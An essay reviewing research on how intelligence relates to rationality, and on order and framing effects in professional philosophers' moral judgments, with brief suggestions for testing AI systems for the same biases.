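*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) contains the figures needed to estimate how large this effect can be. The researchers tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. One test measured neglect of base rates, the overall frequencies of things in a population. For example, someone might read that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, then read a stereotypically male description of a person drawn from it at random. The researchers still counted "woman" as the best answer. Scores on this test correlated at 0.33 with scores on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test that asks people to complete visual patterns. The tests' reliabilities were 0.46 and 0.81, respectively. Correcting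 for these by dividing 0.33 by √(0.46 × 0.81) gives about 0.54, so the true link may be considerably stronger than the raw figure.

Many researchers in this area worry that their measures have poor reliability. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists tasks for measuring individual differences in 41 biases, but gives reliability figures only where researchers had reported them.

A correlation weakens when everyone in a study scores within a narrow band, an effect called restriction of range. Height helps basketball players, for example, but it predicts less about who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are very tall. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and some reasoning skill is 0.5 in the whole population, and a university admits students whose intelligence scores vary only half as much. If the skill depends on intelligence in the same way throughout,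 the correlation among the students will be only about 0.28. Most of Stanovich and West's participants were university students, so their results probably understate the link in the general population. Stanovich, West and Toplak acknowledged this, but pointed out that several of their myside correlations were zero. Narrowing the range of ability shrinks a correlation without removing it, so it can't easily explain several zeros.

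To reduce noise, Burgoyne and colleagues estimated latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common and leave out the random error specific to each one. They built a rationality variable from the base-rate test, Linda-type problems and Wason's cards, and an intelligence variable from ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention. The correlation between the two was 0.54. By that estimate, they share about 29 percent of their variation, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation in rationality unexplained. A model that treated intelligence and rationality as the same ability fitted the data much worse. Earlier studies, some without latent variables, had found similar correlations, including 0.53 between a set of rational-thinking tasks and SAT scores.

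Part of the disagreement with Stanovich and West comes from how each team presented the problems. Stanovich and West list the conjunction effect among the biases unrelated to ability. Burgoyne and colleagues found a raw correlation of 0.39 between scores on the Linda problems and Raven's matrices, but their participants, unlike Stanovich and West's, saw both statements side by side and had to choose the more likely one. More able people may therefore do better on the problem only when they can compare the two statements.

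Burgoyne and colleagues also excluded one of their four rationality tests. One of its questions was how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive result. If 1 percent of people have the disease and the cancer test is right 99.5 percent of the time, the answer is about 67 percent, because some of the many healthy people also test positive. Participants who did better on the other rationality tests gave answers *further* from the correct one here. The researchers said this could be evidence against a single underlying rationality ability, and that they excluded the test because it would make the combined scores hard to interpret. That was reasonable, but the 0.54 describes only the tests that correlated positively with each other. It mostly reflects reasoning about probability, because the Linda problems and the base-rate test contributed far more to the combined score than Wason's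 cards did.

The psychologist Timothy Bates thinks the link is much closer. He tested the rationality and cognitive ability of a large sample of twins, and compared identical twins with fraternal ones to estimate genetic influences. PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* quotes his view that the two fields have "been working on the same problem". According to the article, larger sets of problems could confirm or refine his results. If Bates is right, rationality tests are just another way to measure intelligence. But tests with clear right answers tend to resemble intelligence tests anyway, and neither study covers myside bias, where the evidence for a link is weakest.

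### Wise reasoning

Research on wise reasoning comes closer to studying questions that have no answer key. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues ask people to discuss conflicts between groups or individuals, and score how much participants recognize the limits of their own knowledge, consider other points of view and look for compromise. In a sample of Americans, they found that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while intelligence had no such association with well-being.

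This suggests that the two measures capture different things, but we can't tell from it how different they are, because two measures can correlate strongly even when only one of them predicts a third. The scoring is also based on a particular view of wisdom. Someone who correctly sees that one side of a conflict is simply wrong, and says so without looking for a compromise, would lose points. A philosopher who argued for abolishing slavery in 1750 might have scored badly for that reason.

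### What philosophy students learn

Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick first answer, seems like an obvious thing for philosophical training to improve. The standard test includes a problem about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The arithmetic is easy, but many people answer 10 cents for the ball without checking. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

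Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010), in *Philosophical Temperament*, compared more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found that philosophers were more reflective, even after accounting for general education. They could not tell whether philosophy makes people reflective or reflective people choose philosophy, and recommended following the same people over time to find out. The Cognitive Reflection Test they used also overlaps heavily with intelligence tests. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, a seven-question version correlated at 0.62 with a short intelligence test.

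Selection explains at least part of the difference between philosophers and others. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, in their review *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), found no good evidence that studying philosophy causes the difference. They also gave a version of the reflection test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, who already scored far above the general population.

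In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) then looked for an effect of teaching in a much larger dataset, the surveys that 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities completed at the start and end of their degrees. Of these students, 4,843 majored in philosophy. Students with higher verbal SAT scores were more likely to choose philosophy, with 57 percent higher odds for each standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average). Mathematics scores made no significant difference. Students who rated themselves as more curious, rigorous and open-minded in their first year were also more likely to choose philosophy.

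To separate teaching from selection, Prinzing and Vazquez compared final-year students after adjusting for their scores on entry. They used SAT scores as the baseline for the GRE and LSAT, the tests for admission to graduate school and law school. For the self-ratings, they used the students' own first-year answers. This is how philosophy majors then compared with everyone else:

| Measure in the final year | Difference in favor of philosophy majors, in standard deviations |
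|---|---:|
| GRE Verbal | 0.48 |
| LSAT | 0.35 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | 0.24 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | 0.21 |
| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference |

Among majors with enough students to compare, philosophy majors ranked first on the GRE Verbal, the LSAT and self-rated habits of mind such as curiosity and rigor. They ranked 30th out of 57 on the GRE Quantitative. One would expect this pattern if philosophy teaches people to handle language and arguments but not mathematics.

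The adjusted GRE Verbal averages were 573 for philosophy majors and 540 for others. The 33-point gap equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points. GRE Verbal scores usually had a standard deviation of 100 points or more, so Prinzing and Vazquez probably used the narrower spread among students with similar SAT scores. Measured against the ordinary spread, the gain is at most about a third of a standard deviation.

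The SAT scores are also noisy, partly because the students reported their own, so adjusting for them removes only part of any difference that existed before college. The 57 percent figure implies that philosophy majors started roughly 0.45 standard deviations ahead on the SAT Verbal. If luck and misremembering accounted for a fifth of the variation in reported scores, the adjustment would miss about a fifth of that lead, or roughly 10 GRE points. That could explain part of the 33-point gap, but not most of it.

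Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether only the best philosophy students took the GRE and LSAT, and found no sign of it. The link between SAT scores and taking the later tests was no stronger for philosophy majors than for others. They also weighted students by how likely they were to choose philosophy given their background, and got nearly the same results. But the SAT had no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, so some of the LSAT gap could reflect skills that philosophy majors had on arrival. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times more likely to take the LSAT, and perhaps prepared for it more seriously. Students who found they were bad at arguments may have left the major before the final survey. Some doubt will remain without an experiment that assigns students to majors at random, but teaching probably accounts for at least a modest part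 of the difference.

These tests are limited evidence about philosophical judgment. The GRE and LSAT have answer keys, and a student could learn to spot every invalid inference on the LSAT and still accept a bad premise, as von Neumann's critics say he did. Self-ratings are even weaker evidence, because philosophy courses may teach students to describe themselves as open-minded. In some experiments, the order and framing of questions still affect professional philosophers' judgments. *Certain Philosophical Views Correlate with Reasoning Errors*, a post by the philosopher Nick Byrd, reports this correlation even among people with PhDs.

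### What different correlations would imply for AI

The size of the correlation matters a great deal for people at the top of the range. An IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average and occurs in about one in 30,000 people. If philosophical judgment is also normally distributed and rises linearly with intelligence, with a correlation of *r*, people with this IQ will on average be 4 × *r* standard deviations above the mean in judgment. They will vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), because other things affect judgment too.

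With a correlation of 0.3, their average is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the spread around it is 0.95. To be in the top 2 percent for judgment, someone has to be about 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.89 spreads higher than this group's average. About 19 percent of the group will manage it. The same calculation for other correlations gives very different answers:

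| Correlation between intelligence and judgment | Average judgment at an IQ of 160, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of being in the top 2 percent | Chance of being below average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 48% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 85% | under 0.01% |

If intelligence and good judgment correlate at 0.3, a genius is over nine times as likely as an ordinary person to have excellent judgment. One in ten geniuses still has worse judgment than the average person, enough to supply many stories about foolish Nobel laureates. If the correlation is 0.7, a genius with below-average judgment is almost unknown.

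We can't tell from existing research which row is right for philosophy. The 0.54 from Burgoyne and colleagues comes mainly from probability puzzles, which have correct answers, and the results for myside bias are close to the top row. Philosophy uses both kinds of skill. The puzzle results therefore give some support to the view that AI systems will become good at philosophy by default as they become more capable, while the myside bias results give some reason to doubt it.

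In the studies of warnings, more intelligent people were better at setting their opinions aside when told to, but not when nobody told them to. If AI systems are similar, a system might reason well about an argument when its instructions say to ignore what it already believes, but show the usual bias when a user simply asks for its opinion. Developers could check for this by also testing the system without such instructions. Otherwise they might overestimate its judgment.

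Applying the calculation to a system more intelligent than any person also requires assuming that the straight line continues beyond the human range. Even near the top of that range, the line is mostly guesswork, because a random sample of 331 people would almost certainly include nobody with an IQ of 160. A correlation from such a sample mainly describes people much nearer the average. If the line does continue, even a weak correlation could make good judgment likely. With a correlation of only 0.3, a system 10 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, if that figure means anything, would have about an 84 percent chance of reaching the human top 2 percent for judgment. But if judgment stops improving beyond an IQ of 160, the chance would stay at 19 percent however intelligent the system became.

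## Order and framing effects in professional philosophers

Studying philosophy probably improves verbal reasoning scores a little, but that doesn't settle whether professional philosophers judge philosophical cases more reliably than other people do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by giving the same moral cases to philosophers and to other people in different orders. If philosophers had learned to judge the cases on their merits, the order should have affected them less than it affected others.

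### The 2012 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared three groups who answered an online questionnaire. The philosophers had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, and most came from departments in a well-known ranking of doctoral programs. The academic non-philosophers had an advanced degree in another field, and the non-academics had no advanced degree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked separately at 91 philosophers with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics.

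Participants rated actions on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". The actions came in pairs, each illustrating a distinction that moral philosophers debate. Trolley-type pairs contrasted killing one person as a means of saving others with killing one person as a side effect of saving them. In an action-omission pair, one person snatches a life vest from someone who is drowning, while another fails to offer the drowning person a vest. In a moral luck pair, one drunk driver hits a tree and another, who drove no more recklessly, hits a girl. This pair raises the question of whether people deserve more blame for results they couldn't control.

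Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted how often people gave both actions in a pair the same rating. These are the counts for the switch and push versions of the trolley problem:

| Group | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, push first | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| Academic non-philosophers | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Ethics subgroup of the philosophers | 50% | 75% | 25 |

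The philosophers' verdicts depended on the order at least as much as anyone else's. The differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance, so philosophers may well be no worse than other people, but nothing in the table suggests that they are better. If the 91 ethicists were split evenly between the two orders, the margin of error on their 25-point shift is about 19 points either way. In the moral luck and action-omission cases, order effects were also about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers.

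Order mainly changes judgments of the switch case. People who read the push case first usually condemn pushing, and then condemn pulling the lever too. People who read the switch case first usually approve of pulling the lever but still condemn pushing. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* that earlier experiments show the same pattern, in which order affects only judgments of actions that people normally find acceptable.

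### Principles that followed the verdicts

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. This is the standard explanation of why someone may pull the lever but not push the man, since pushing him uses his death to save the five, while the death caused by pulling the lever is only a side effect of saving them. Participants read a description of both kinds of killing and said whether using a death as a means was better, worse or the same.

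Schwitzgebel (2012) reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that philosophers' answers varied with the order in which they had read the cases, while non-philosophers' answers did not. Of the philosophers who had read the switch version first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read the push version first. The gap grew when the moral luck cases were also ordered to encourage the same pattern of answers. When both pairs were arranged to make people rate the cases differently, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both were arranged to make people rate them alike. Among the ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

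All of these philosophers had read every case before answering, so both groups had the same information. At least 42 percent of them would therefore have answered differently if the cases had been arranged the other way. Schwitzgebel suspected that many non-philosophers had not noticed the connection between the general question and the cases. He concluded that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill mainly to find principles that justify verdicts already shaped by irrelevant factors.

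A commenter, Jeremy Pierce, objected that this might be good method. Some philosophers think we should start from verdicts on particular cases and look for whatever principle underlies them. On that view, they should change the principle to fit the verdicts. Schwitzgebel answered that someone could find a true principle this way, and even defend it well. But if her principle depends on which case she happened to read first, it rests on something she would reject as a reason.

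The evidence for this effect on principles is weaker than the evidence for order effects on judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect among philosophers for double effect and moral luck, but not for the principle that separates actions from omissions. Schwitzgebel called the action-omission results messy because order had shifted ratings of the two sets of cases in opposite directions. He and Cushman also failed to replicate the double effect result.

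### More time and more expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed their study to give philosophers a good chance to do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from American departments they had not contacted before. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics and 167 others who claimed competence in it.

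Half of the participants, chosen at random, received instructions to reflect by considering arguments for and against their initial view and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. The rest received no special instructions.

Everyone rated the switch case and either the push case or the trapdoor case. In the push case, the agent shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar. In the trapdoor case, the agent pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The agent uses the victim's body to stop the boxcar in both cases, but makes physical contact only in the push case.

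Participants in the push and switch condition read and rated the two cases one at a time, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Schwitzgebel and Cushman excluded the 2 percent of participants who rated the switch worse than the push. Of the remaining 689, 24 percent gave both cases the same rating when the switch came first, and 45 percent did when the push came first.

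The trapdoor pair showed a similar gap, 46 percent compared with 70 percent. The average rating of the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after either of the others. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average rating of the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad.

### Philosophers against other academics

Schwitzgebel and Cushman concluded that philosophers were no less subject to order effects than other academics, but this is a little too strong for the boxcar cases. By a rough calculation from their published percentages, philosophers treated the cases alike about 39 percent of the time when the switch case came first and 53 percent when it came second, a shift of 14 points. Non-philosophers went from about 33 to 60 percent, a shift of 27 points. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own analysis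 (*p* = 0.08), so it could be chance, but it is weak evidence that order affected philosophers less.

Training in ethics is an unlikely explanation, however, because the ethicists' answers shifted more than their colleagues' did. Ethics professors went from 26 percent to 56 percent, about as large a shift as the non-philosophers', while other philosophers went from 42 percent to 52 percent. The difference between the two groups of philosophers wasn't quite significant either, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warned against reading much into it because they had made many comparisons.

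The framing results are clearer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman adapted Tversky and Kahneman's problem into two disasters, a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each disaster again offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Each participant read about both disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. On the first disaster they read about, people chose the risky program this often:

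| Group | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 |

So at least 47 percent of the philosophers would have chosen differently if the wording had been different. These results are also precise enough to rule out a large benefit of training. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured each framing effect as an odds ratio, meaning the odds of choosing the gamble under one wording divided by the odds under the other. It was 7.9 for philosophers and 6.4 for the rest. Their confidence interval implies that the philosophers' ratio is at least about three-quarters of the others', which would still leave a very large framing effect. (They coded their variables as +1 and −1, so one has to raise the published lower limit of 0.93 to the fourth power to get this figure.)

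When people, including philosophers, reached the second disaster, their choices moved toward those that the opposite wording produced. For example, someone who had just preferred the gamble when the options were described as deaths was more likely to gamble when they were described as lives saved.

### Reflection and familiarity

Participants who were told to reflect took the instructions seriously. Their median response time on the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds in the other condition. Reflection also made them less likely to treat the two boxcar cases alike (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the other participants). But the gap between the two orders did not shrink. Those who reflected seem to have thought of more reasons to distinguish the cases without becoming less sensitive to which one they had read first. A minute and a half is a short time for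 philosophical reflection, though it is longer than people usually spend on a survey question.

When Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked participants what they already knew, 77 percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20 percent claimed expertise. For framing effects and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, the figures were 62, 26 and 13 percent. None of these subgroups showed significantly smaller effects than other philosophers, and if anything, their order effects were slightly larger. Even philosophers who knew about framing effects and had just read an instruction to think about other ways of describing the case seemed no less susceptible to them. The subgroups were small, though, so the study could have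 missed a moderate benefit.

The effect of order on endorsement of principles did not replicate in 2015, when 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the switch case first and 62 percent after reading it second. The 2012 gap was 16 points in the opposite direction, which lies well outside the margin of error. The 2015 questionnaire differed from the earlier one in that it put the disaster problems between the boxcar cases and the question about principles, and it had no moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison.

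Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find a related effect when they asked whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better or worse than harming them less directly. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor case, 32 percent said it was better, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. So some evidence suggests that philosophers adjust their principles to the cases they have just read, but the drop from 70 to 28 percent comes from one experiment, and the same team did not reproduce it.

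### What the comparison groups control for

The 2015 comparison group controls for advanced education. Nearly all the participants were American, and the median age bracket was 45 to 54 in both groups. The philosophers differed from the comparison group in their training and in whatever leads people to choose philosophy and stay in it. If philosophy attracted people unusually sensitive to order and wording, training could have helped them without giving them an advantage over other academics. Such selection seems unlikely, because Livengood and colleagues found philosophers to be more reflective than people with similar schooling.

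The studies compare philosophers with people who have other advanced training, but they didn't measure intelligence. People with doctorates probably score above average on intelligence tests, but that is true of both groups, so the studies can't tell us whether the more intelligent philosophers gave more stable judgments than the less intelligent ones. The 2012 study also included people without advanced degrees, whose order effect on the trolley cases was 15 points, compared with 16 for academics outside philosophy. This is weak evidence that general ability doesn't help much, but these people had volunteered to answer a questionnaire about moral puzzles, so they may not have been typical.

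Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence of the same pattern in another profession. In a 2014 experiment by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts, who assess information for government agencies, showed larger framing effects than college students.

### Whether familiar cases test expertise

Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the 2012 study gave the two groups different tasks. Most people have to work out an answer to a trolley case because it is new to them. A philosopher has seen the case before, has probably taught it, and can report the view she already holds. In a later exchange with Schwitzgebel, Rini gave the example of Peter Singer, who has argued for decades that ignoring distant poverty is like ignoring a child drowning in front of you. Singer wouldn't need to stop and think if someone at a conference asked him whether the two are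 alike.

Remembered answers shouldn't depend on the order of the questions, so Rini would expect philosophers to show no order effect here even if their training hasn't improved their judgment. They did show one, and she suggests that some participants may not have been trained philosophers, or may have rushed through without recognizing the cases. Others may never have formed a view and picked an answer only because the questionnaire required one. Rini points to an online survey of professional philosophers that offered more options, in which only about 48 percent plainly accepted or rejected pulling the lever. The rest gave answers such as leaning one way or saying that there is no fact of the matter.

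Or philosophers' views may change from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks even this would be harmless if they know their views are unstable. She borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a considered judgment, which is one made with confidence and held steadily over time. Philosophers are supposed to build theories on considered judgments, so it matters little if they waver on cases they know they are unsure about. There is some evidence that people can tell which of their judgments are steady. In an experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright, non-philosophers' confident judgments were less sensitive to order than their hesitant ones.

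Schwitzgebel replied that most of the philosophers had answered within days of an email asking department chairs to pass on the invitation, which makes it unlikely that many were impostors. The median response times, 40 seconds for the first case and 34 for the second, were long enough for a thoughtful answer to a short question. He thought unstable views were the best explanation. He and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly to test Rini's idea that philosophers know when their views are unstable. In that study, philosophers who said their opinions were stable showed order effects as large as everyone else's.

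Rini was not convinced, because people don't like to call their professional opinions unstable, and a participant may not mean by "stable" what the argument requires. The questionnaire also had no "not sure" option. Her worry is reasonable, but anyone who shares it has to explain why self-described experts, people with long-held views and people who had spent twice as long on the question did no better. Her claim that order should not affect familiar answers is also a guess about how memory works, and memories can change with context too.

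In part of her argument, Rini misreads the 42-point difference in support for the doctrine of double effect as showing that only 42 percent of philosophers were affected. But 42 percent is a minimum, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Most philosophers' views may have been stable, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledged, but the figure doesn't show that they were.

Rini proposed a better test, in which researchers would question the same philosophers on two occasions, ask how confident they are, let them say they have no settled view, and check whether the confident answers change. This would measure instability in individuals, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman could only infer from differences between groups.

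### Learning from the case that came first

Another objection is that an order effect can be reasonable. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that most experiments record an answer after each case, so a participant may learn something from one case and apply it to the next. Suppose someone reads the push version first and realizes that she objects to sacrificing one person for others. She then condemns the switch for the same reason. Someone who reads the switch first may reach the same realization when she gets to the push version, but she has already rated the switch. The two women now agree, yet their recorded ratings differ. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect and reserve the term "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains after everyone has seen all the cases.

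Learning could explain much of the order effect in people who have never thought about trolley problems. It is a much less plausible explanation for philosophers, most of whom already knew both cases and had little to learn from rereading them. If it were correct, philosophers familiar with the problem should have shown a smaller effect than the others, and they didn't. Schwitzgebel also replied that he and Cushman had asked about the doctrine of double effect after participants had read all the cases, which meets Horne and Livengood's standard. But he and Cushman could not reproduce the order effect on that question in 2015, so his point about familiarity is the stronger defense.

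Horne and Livengood add that order also affects perception, which we still trust. Schwitzgebel agrees that an order effect alone proves little, and says the size and frequency of such effects matter more. He and Cushman found order effects in every type of case they tested, and the effects typically shifted 10 to 20 percent of answers.

The framing results face a similar challenge. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read the numbers of saved and dead as minimums. On that reading, the safe program really is better than the risky one in the version about lives saved and worse in the version about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their data. The second disaster's wording was as open to this reading as the first's, yet the pattern was weaker there. And people who know the problem should know that the numbers are exact, so they should have shown smaller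 framing effects, but they didn't.

### From the questionnaire to the study

An order effect in a questionnaire might not distort philosophy as people practice it, because philosophers seldom judge two cases in quick succession without any argument around them. They read papers, discuss them and return to the question months later. One possible exception is the loop case, where the side track curves back and the one person's body is needed to stop the trolley. Many moral philosophers accept turning the trolley in this case. In the discussion of the 2012 results, the philosopher Michael Otsuka wondered whether they do so because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced it to them alongside the ordinary switch case. When he gave students a footbridge case and then a looped version of it before they had seen the switch, a majority of those who offered an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one in both.

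Schwitzgebel said that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and had seen no strong relationship between the order in which an author presented the cases and the view the author reached. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to interpret because authors choose the order themselves and may put first whichever case suits their conclusion.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't expect someone like Thomson, who had written about these cases for years, to change her verdict depending on the order in which she saw them. They said their results surprised them, but they were still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from order effects. Schwitzgebel argued that the problem would remain even then, because the philosophers who read the specialists' papers decide which arguments the profession accepts.

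In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, the philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann discuss their later and larger study, in which moral philosophers' judgments were still affected by whether a choice was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. More than one team has therefore found a framing effect in trained philosophers, but the findings about order and principles rest mainly on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two experiments.

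### Checking AI systems for the same distortion

Years of training, knowledge of the bias and a request to reflect did not remove order and framing effects in philosophers, so AI developers shouldn't assume that a capable system is free of them. A language model may have read most of what philosophers have published about trolley problems and be able to explain framing effects, but many of the philosophers in the 2015 study could explain them too. If a model said its view was settled, that would also be weak evidence, since philosophers who said the same shifted as much as the rest.

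The test Rini wanted is much easier to run on an AI system. Developers can give one system the same cases in separate conversations, varying the order or wording, and see whether its verdicts change. They should also ask for a general principle at the end of each conversation. If the principle changes with the order of the cases, the system's explanations will make the order effect look like a reasoned position, and users will find it harder to notice.

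Developers may also be able to correct order effects in AI systems, even though philosophers could not correct their own. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that training with feedback might reduce bias better than reflection does, and philosophers rarely get clear feedback on their verdicts. Developers could penalize a system whenever its answer depends on the order of the cases, though this would make its verdicts consistent without necessarily making them right.

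## Other tests of philosophers' judgments

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested order and wording. Other researchers have tested whether philosophers' verdicts also depend on who performs the act, how many options that person has, the philosopher's own personality, or the everyday associations of words, none of which should matter. Their results are more mixed than Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. One striking finding has failed to replicate, and on another test philosophers may have done better than other people.

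### You or someone else

If a stranger may pull the lever in the trolley problem, then presumably you may too, if nothing else differs. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether philosophers' verdicts follow this rule. They used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveler finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers the traveler a choice to kill one villager himself and have the rest released. Some participants read that they were the traveler, while others read that the traveler was a man named Jim. Everyone then said whether the traveler was morally obligated to shoot. The researchers surveyed 40 undergraduates at Rutgers University and, at a conference, 62 philosophers with doctorates.

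In a second experiment, Tobia and his colleagues asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to pull the lever in the switch version of the trolley problem. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had already put the same question to undergraduates. These are the percentages who said yes:

| Question | Group | "You" | Jim or John |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
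| Obligated to shoot one villager? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to pull the lever? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to pull the lever? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The undergraduates were more likely to say that Jim had to shoot than that they themselves did, while the philosophers were more likely to say it of themselves than of Jim. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' moral intuitions differ from other people's but show no sign of being more reliable.

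One might object that the change from "John" to "you" is relevant, because someone who imagines herself at the lever knows a good deal about her own motives and abilities but nothing about John's. Tobia and his colleagues answered that this objection would help philosophers only if they have better motives than ordinary people, or some similar advantage. They cited research by Schwitzgebel suggesting that ethicists behave no better than anyone else.

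The small samples are a bigger problem. A gap of 27 points among 62 philosophers comes to about eight people, and the gap in the trolley experiment comes to about six. When Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested the same effect in a study designed to detect it, they found no sign of it in philosophers or lay people. Another team had also failed to reproduce it. The effect probably isn't real, at least in the form Tobia and his colleagues reported.

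### Extra options

Most people, including most moral philosophers, think it is wrong to push the large stranger off the footbridge. The philosopher Peter Unger argued in the 1990s that they would change their minds if the story included further, irrelevant options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested his claim on lay people and moral philosophers. Adding options raised the ratings for pushing, and it affected the moral philosophers no less than the lay people.

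An extra option can sometimes change what someone ought to do. Giving money to a mediocre charity may be fine until you learn that the same money would save a life elsewhere. But that option makes an acceptable act look worse, and it is harder to see how an option that nobody should take could make a wrong act acceptable. More likely, people judge an act partly by comparing it with the alternatives in front of them.

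### Five effects in one study

Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study, which found that moral philosophers still respond to wording about lives saved or lost, also tested four other effects. They accepted as experts only people who had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and specialized or claimed competence in ethics. They excluded 639 respondents mainly because they lacked the degree and 563 because they lacked the background in ethics. They then recruited as many lay people as experts. They had published their analysis plan in advance.

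Each participant read either the positive or the negative version of all five stories, assigned at random. In Horvath and Wiegmann's Focus story, a man named Carl sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but then a fisherman in its path will die. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved (positive version) or the fisherman being killed (negative version). The facts are the same in both versions, since participants have already read what will happen to all six people.

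Prospect was a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Accounting was based on the finding that people treat equal financial costs differently depending on how they mentally categorize them. Perspective tested whether it matters if a case is about "you" or someone else. Decoy tested whether adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better, as it sometimes does for shoppers. In the table, a "clear" effect passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a "weak" effect passed only a looser test that counts shifts in the expected direction.

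| Story | Lay people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Clear | None detected |
| Prospect | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | None detected | None detected |
| Decoy | Weak | Weak |

Philosophers did better on Focus and about the same on the other four stories, but their advantage on Focus is less secure than it looks in the table. An effect that just passes a significance test in one group and just misses it in another could be the same size in both. Horvath and Wiegmann tested directly whether expertise changed the pattern of effects, and the result fell short of significance (*p* = 0.064). Over the five stories together, the wording affected lay people's judgments somewhat more than philosophers', but that difference wasn't significant either.

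Running several tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If none of five effects existed, and each test had a 5 percent chance of finding one anyway, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Horvath and Wiegmann didn't adjust for this, because they regarded the five effects as distinct. When a reader of their post on Daily Nous asked about it, one of them answered that the Prospect result would survive an adjustment but the Focus result would not. He still expected Focus to replicate, partly because he had an intuition that philosophers would resist it. He admitted that he had once had the same intuition about Prospect.

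Another reader suggested that "killed" might make people imagine that Carl intends to kill the fisherman, and that people are usually right to judge intentional killings harshly. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests such an intention, and that if lay people assumed one anyway, philosophers at least understood the story better. That seems right. Understanding the story better would be a real skill, but a different one from judging whether Carl should make the noises.

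### Outgoing people and free will

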